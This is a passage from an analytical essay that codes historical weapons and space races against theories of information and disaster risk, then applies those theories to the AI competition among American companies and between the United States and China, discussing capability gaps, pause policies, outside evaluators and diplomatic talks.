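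| Soviet Union, atomic bomb, 1945–49 | Public | Far behind | Far behind | High | Sped up | High |
| Soviet Union, hydrogen bomb, 1949–55 | Private | Far behind | Just behind? | High | Sped up | Mixed |
| United States, hydrogen bomb, 1950–54 | Private | Far ahead | Just ahead? | High | Sped up | High? |
| Britain, hydrogen bomb, 1954–57 | Public | Far behind | Far behind | Low | Sped up | High |
| United States, bombers, mid-1950s | Private | Far ahead | Just behind? | High | Sped up | – |
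| United States, missiles, 1957–61 | Private | Just ahead? | Far behind? | High | Sped up | – |
| United States, missiles, 1961–67 | Public | Far ahead? | Far ahead | High | Sped up? | – |
| Soviet Union, missiles, 1960 | Public | Just behind | Just behind? | High | Sped up | High |
| United States, satellites, 1957–58 | Public | Just behind | Just behind | High | Sped up | – |
| Soviet Union, Voskhod 1, 1964 | Public | Just ahead | Just ahead | High | Sped up | High |
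| United States, Apollo 1, 1967 | Public? | Far ahead? | Just ahead? | High | – | High? |
| Soviet Union, Soyuz 1, 1967 | Public | Just behind | Just behind | High | – | High |
| Soviet Union, flight round the Moon, 1968 | Public | Just behind | Just behind | High | – | Low |
| United States, Apollo 8, 1968 | Public | Just ahead | Just ahead | High | – | Low? |
| Soviet Union, N1 rocket, 1969 | Public | Far behind | Far behind? | High | – | High? |
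| Soviet Union, biological weapons, from 1973 | Private | Far ahead | Just behind? | High | Sped up | High? |
| United States, biological weapons, 1973–89 | Private | Far behind | – | High | Held back | – |
| South Africa, atomic bomb, 1974–89 | Public? | Far behind | Far behind | High | Sped up | – |
| South Africa's neighbours, 1977–89 | Private | Far behind | Far behind? | High | Held back | – |
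| Argentina and Brazil, 1980–91 | Public | Level | Level | Low? | Held back | – |
| West Germany and Japan, from 1970 | Public | Far behind | Far behind | High | Held back | – |
| North Korea, 1993–2006 | Public | Far behind | Far behind | High | Sped up | – |

Two-thirds of the rows contain at least one doubtful entry, and another coder would probably change some of the others. The two-year limit is arbitrary. Raising it to five years would make the Soviet atomic bomb fit the table of four cases, but the Soviet hydrogen bomb would no longer fit. The time a laggard took to catch up also depends partly on its response. The first American satellite followed Sputnik so closely partly because the government hurried.

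### How many cases fit each view?

For comparison with the match counts, the last column shows how well someone would do by always guessing the riskier outcome. The counts for laggards include level rivals and use the real gap.

| View | Prediction | Cases that fit | Always guessing the riskier outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing less is safer | Disaster risk is high when information is public and low when it is private | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
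| Openness is usually safer | The laggard's disaster risk follows the table of four cases | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Openness is usually safer | The laggard's entry risk follows the table of four cases | 5 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Leads and hostility matter most | Hostile laggards have a high disaster risk and others a low one | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Leads and hostility matter most | Hostile laggards speed up and others hold back | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
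| Mistaken beliefs and domestic interests | Competitors that speed up are in a better position than they think | 7 of 17 | – |

None of the first three views does better than the guess, partly because the predictions are simplified. The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues also depends on decisiveness, which nobody can code reliably for these cases. The view based on leads and hostility makes an exception for laggards too weak to compete, which would add South Africa's neighbours to its successes. But hostility is high in 24 of the 27 rows, so these cases hardly test whether it matters.

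The original table fits even its own examples poorly. The space race and the treaty fit if the outcome is entry into the race, but South Africa's neighbours do not. The missile race no longer counts as an example because the United States was not really behind.

The pattern is clearer for mistaken beliefs. In all seven cases that fit, the competitor could not see its rival's capability. Only one other competitor sped up under private information, and it underestimated how far behind it was. None of the nine that sped up under public information made a comparable mistake. This is partly true by definition, since a government that can check a rival's strength is less likely to misjudge it. The pattern still suggests that better information could prevent some build-ups, though not North Korea's or the Soviet atomic bomb. The table can't show how much domestic interests mattered, because classifying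 them would require a separate rule and much better records.

The evidence on disaster risk is weaker, though it seems to suggest that knowing less is safer. All five firm "high" ratings come from competitors that could see their rival, but four of the five are Soviet, so the Soviet system could explain them just as well. Three of the five cases, the missile explosion and the two space flights, endangered only the programme's own people. Historians also know most about risky decisions that led to accidents, so the table probably misses many that ended well.

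### Larger studies of arms races and war

Political scientists who study whether arms races lead to war have far more cases, but their results still depend heavily on how they code each case. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, multiplied the rates at which two powers were expanding their forces before a dispute, intending the product to be high only when both were arming quickly. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes with an arms race and in only 3 of the 71 without one.

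Multiplying the rates can make a one-sided build-up look like a race. Two powers that each expand by 10 percent score 100, but if one expands by 40 percent and the other by 3 percent, they score 120. Critics also objected that Wallace counted each pair of countries in the world wars separately, so a few large wars provided much of his evidence.

Diehl (1983) criticised Wallace's coding and tried to reproduce his result with disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. War followed 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race and 9 of 73 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Michael Horn developed another measure in his dissertation, *Arms races and the international system*, and found only a moderate link between arms races and war. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Horn found that brief periods of rapid arming did not make war more likely.

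Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by combining Diehl's and Horn's measures with different sets of disputes. She found a positive link between arms races and war every time, even when she excluded the disputed pairs from the world wars. In one comparison, war followed 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race and 17 of 204 without one, so war was about three times as likely with a race. It was about nineteen times as likely in Wallace's data and twice as likely in Diehl's.

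Sample also found that in many of the races Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful, the countries went to war with each other within five years. The same race can therefore be classified as peaceful or as ending in war, depending on how long a period the researcher considers. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that researchers still needed to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if, for example, hostility caused both the arming and the war.

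These studies are about war, so they can't show whether races cause accidents. The Soviet-American missile race counts as peaceful in such data, although an explosion during the race killed scores of people. Measures based on military spending or the size of armed forces would tend to miss a secret weapons laboratory, which can be very dangerous but fairly cheap. The studies also don't record what each side knew about the other, which is the main question in the race models.

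### What a proper test would need

A proper test would start with a list of races drawn up before anyone looked at how they turned out. The list would include quiet races and ones that never got going. Two people who did not know the theory would classify each race separately, and the researchers would report how often the two agreed.

Researchers should measure safety decisions rather than accidents, because luck affects accidents too much. They could count the tests a programme skipped, the safety rules it waived, and the warnings its managers overruled. They would also need to know how large the possible harm was and who would have suffered it.

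The small number of cases is a bigger obstacle. Suppose openness raises the share of reckless laggards from 30 to 60 percent when the gap is small, and lowers it from 60 to 30 percent when the gap is large. Even with effects this large, researchers would need about 42 races for each combination of openness and gap size, or 168 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting each effect by the usual statistical standard. There probably haven't been that many well-documented races for dangerous technologies.

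Comparing one programme before and after its information changed would help more. The satellite photographs of 1961 changed what American officials knew about Soviet missiles, while the rivals, their hostility and the technology stayed much the same. Records of safety decisions from the years before and after could show whether the correction made the American programme more careful. Other conditions could also have changed that year, but far fewer than differ between South Africa and the space race.

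### How close are the leading AI developers?

Classifying the AI race now avoids the hindsight that affects the historical cases, because nobody knows its outcome yet. The AI race is two races, one among American companies and one between the United States and China.

The AI companies are close in capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, while the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that a typical model led for about seven weeks.

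Seven weeks understates how long a company stays ahead, because some new top-ranked models replaced one from the same company. Even so, a company that spent an extra three months on safety tests would have a good chance of losing first place.

The gap between the two countries is larger but still well under two years. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025.

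Other estimates compare test scores. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reported that the gap had fallen from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. If the two figures use the same measure, China has not closed the gap further since then. But a gap in test scores doesn't measure how long it would take to catch up.

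Even estimates from one source can seem inconsistent. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months, or 8 index points. It also finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months rather than four.

One reason is that progress comes in jumps. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the estimated gap depends on whether one compares a laggard with the next leading model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend. These differences don't matter under a two-year rule, but they could matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to accept a three-month delay.

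The test scores are also closer to a measure of performance than of capability. In the race models, a competitor can score lower because it has fewer resources or because it puts more of them into safety. Caixin Global reports that the United States leads in private investment, at $285.9 billion, and in models released, with 50 to China's 30. The gap in resources may therefore be wider than the gap in scores.

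### What can rivals see?

Anyone can test a released AI model, so information about it is public, but information about companies' newer, unreleased models is often private. Fudenberg and Koh built this difference into their model of rivals that see each other's work only after a delay.

Even a short delay in releasing a new model can mean that the company at the top of the public ranking is already behind. If the leading score rises by 14 points a year, a company that keeps a new model secret for three months hides about 3.5 points of progress. That is more than the roughly 2 points the leading score rises during the seven weeks a typical model stays in first place.

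Public tests can mislead too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same test results and disagree about who is ahead.

This makes the table of four cases hard to apply to AI. If the released models matter most, the race has public information and a small gap, and the table predicts high risk. If the unreleased models matter most, information is private and the table predicts low risk.

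### Does a small lead decide the AI race?

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect belief in decisiveness to grow with confidence in rapid progress. In AI, the most important of these beliefs is that AI systems will speed up AI research. Rendall and colleagues describe how each generation of systems could help build the next, and think the early stages may already be visible in the work of AI coding agents.

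If progress speeds up, the same delay could produce a larger gap in capability. At 14 points a year, a company three months behind trails by 3.5 points. If progress became four times as fast, the same three-month delay would leave it 14 points behind.

Such a lead may not last. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to wipe out any advantage, while others point out that new ideas still have to pass through procurement and production. Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread within months, so giving up safety rules for a temporary lead makes no sense. That is a good argument against a country weakening its rules in the hope of a lasting advantage. It is less reassuring about companies, because in the race models close rivals have the most to gain from cutting corners on safety.

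People also confuse decisiveness with the size of the prize. Some believe that the first country to develop AI far beyond human ability could dominate the world. This would make losing worse, which counts as higher enmity in the models, but it does not mean that a lead of a few months is enough to win.

In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that media hype about imminent human-level AI could raise the danger, because experts believed such AI was still decades away. They cited a survey in which experts gave AI a 50 percent chance of surpassing people at all job tasks by 2060. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that many people now expect such systems within a decade, and that a few say such systems already exist.

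"Decades away" is therefore no longer a fair summary of what experts think, although some still hold that view. The change matters because the article's advice favours openness early in a race and secrecy near the end. Someone who accepted the model in 2023 could reasonably recommend disclosure for AI, but if they now think the final stage has begun and small leads decide the outcome, they would have to recommend secrecy.

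### Pauses, evaluators and talks

AI companies have begun to say openly that their caution depends on their rivals. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had changed its safety policy so that it would no longer pause development when its safeguards were inadequate if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues predicts something close to this when very small advantages decide the race, since the leader's safety then rises in proportion to its lead. The policy is milder than the model, because a company that declines to pause can still keep its other safeguards. On the view that knowing less is safer, Anthropic's ability to estimate its lead is itself the problem. Those who stress mistaken beliefs and domestic interests would ask who decides whether the lead is significant, since a company that wants to continue has a reason to judge it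 small.

Fudenberg and Koh describe a more demanding form of restraint. Under their strategy, a leader pauses until either its rival or safety research catches up, and tied companies pause together unless they are already too far ahead of safety research. A company that pauses only when it is ahead follows the leader's part of this strategy but does not commit to pausing in a tie, which seems the more likely situation when leads are so short.

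Some AI executives and computer scientists have supported slowing down together. Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development to give safety research time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop the necessary tools internationally. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead. The safety concerns and the critics' warning could both be valid, since a company can fear a disaster and also benefit from fewer competitors.

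The news agency ANI reported that Amodei's proposal included outside evaluators working inside AI companies, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had both pledged to accept them. Evaluators could shorten the period in which a company can race undetected, which makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But if evaluators told close rivals exactly where each one stood, the companies might become less careful, according to the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Evaluators could avoid some of this danger by publishing what they find about safeguards but not who is ahead. The evidence from 1961 suggests that independent checks can correct a mistaken belief without stopping the build-up it caused.

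It is unclear whether the United States and China are both racing. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, although many Americans say that such a race is under way. Abiri notes that OpenAI and Google have both described a global contest when advising the American government on AI policy. Companies that want lighter regulation have a reason to emphasise foreign competition, much as the Air Force had a reason to report a missile gap. The companies may still be right, and China's intentions are harder to observe than its AI models.

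In September 2026, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on advanced AI. Lower hostility would make a race safer in nearly all the models, so most of the views support talks that would build trust. They differ on how much each side should reveal. Exchanging accident reports would be the easiest first step, since these need not reveal who is ahead.

The talks could also provide some evidence about whether mistaken beliefs or domestic interests drive the American effort. If the talks convinced American officials that China was not racing, observers could see whether those officials then slowed down.
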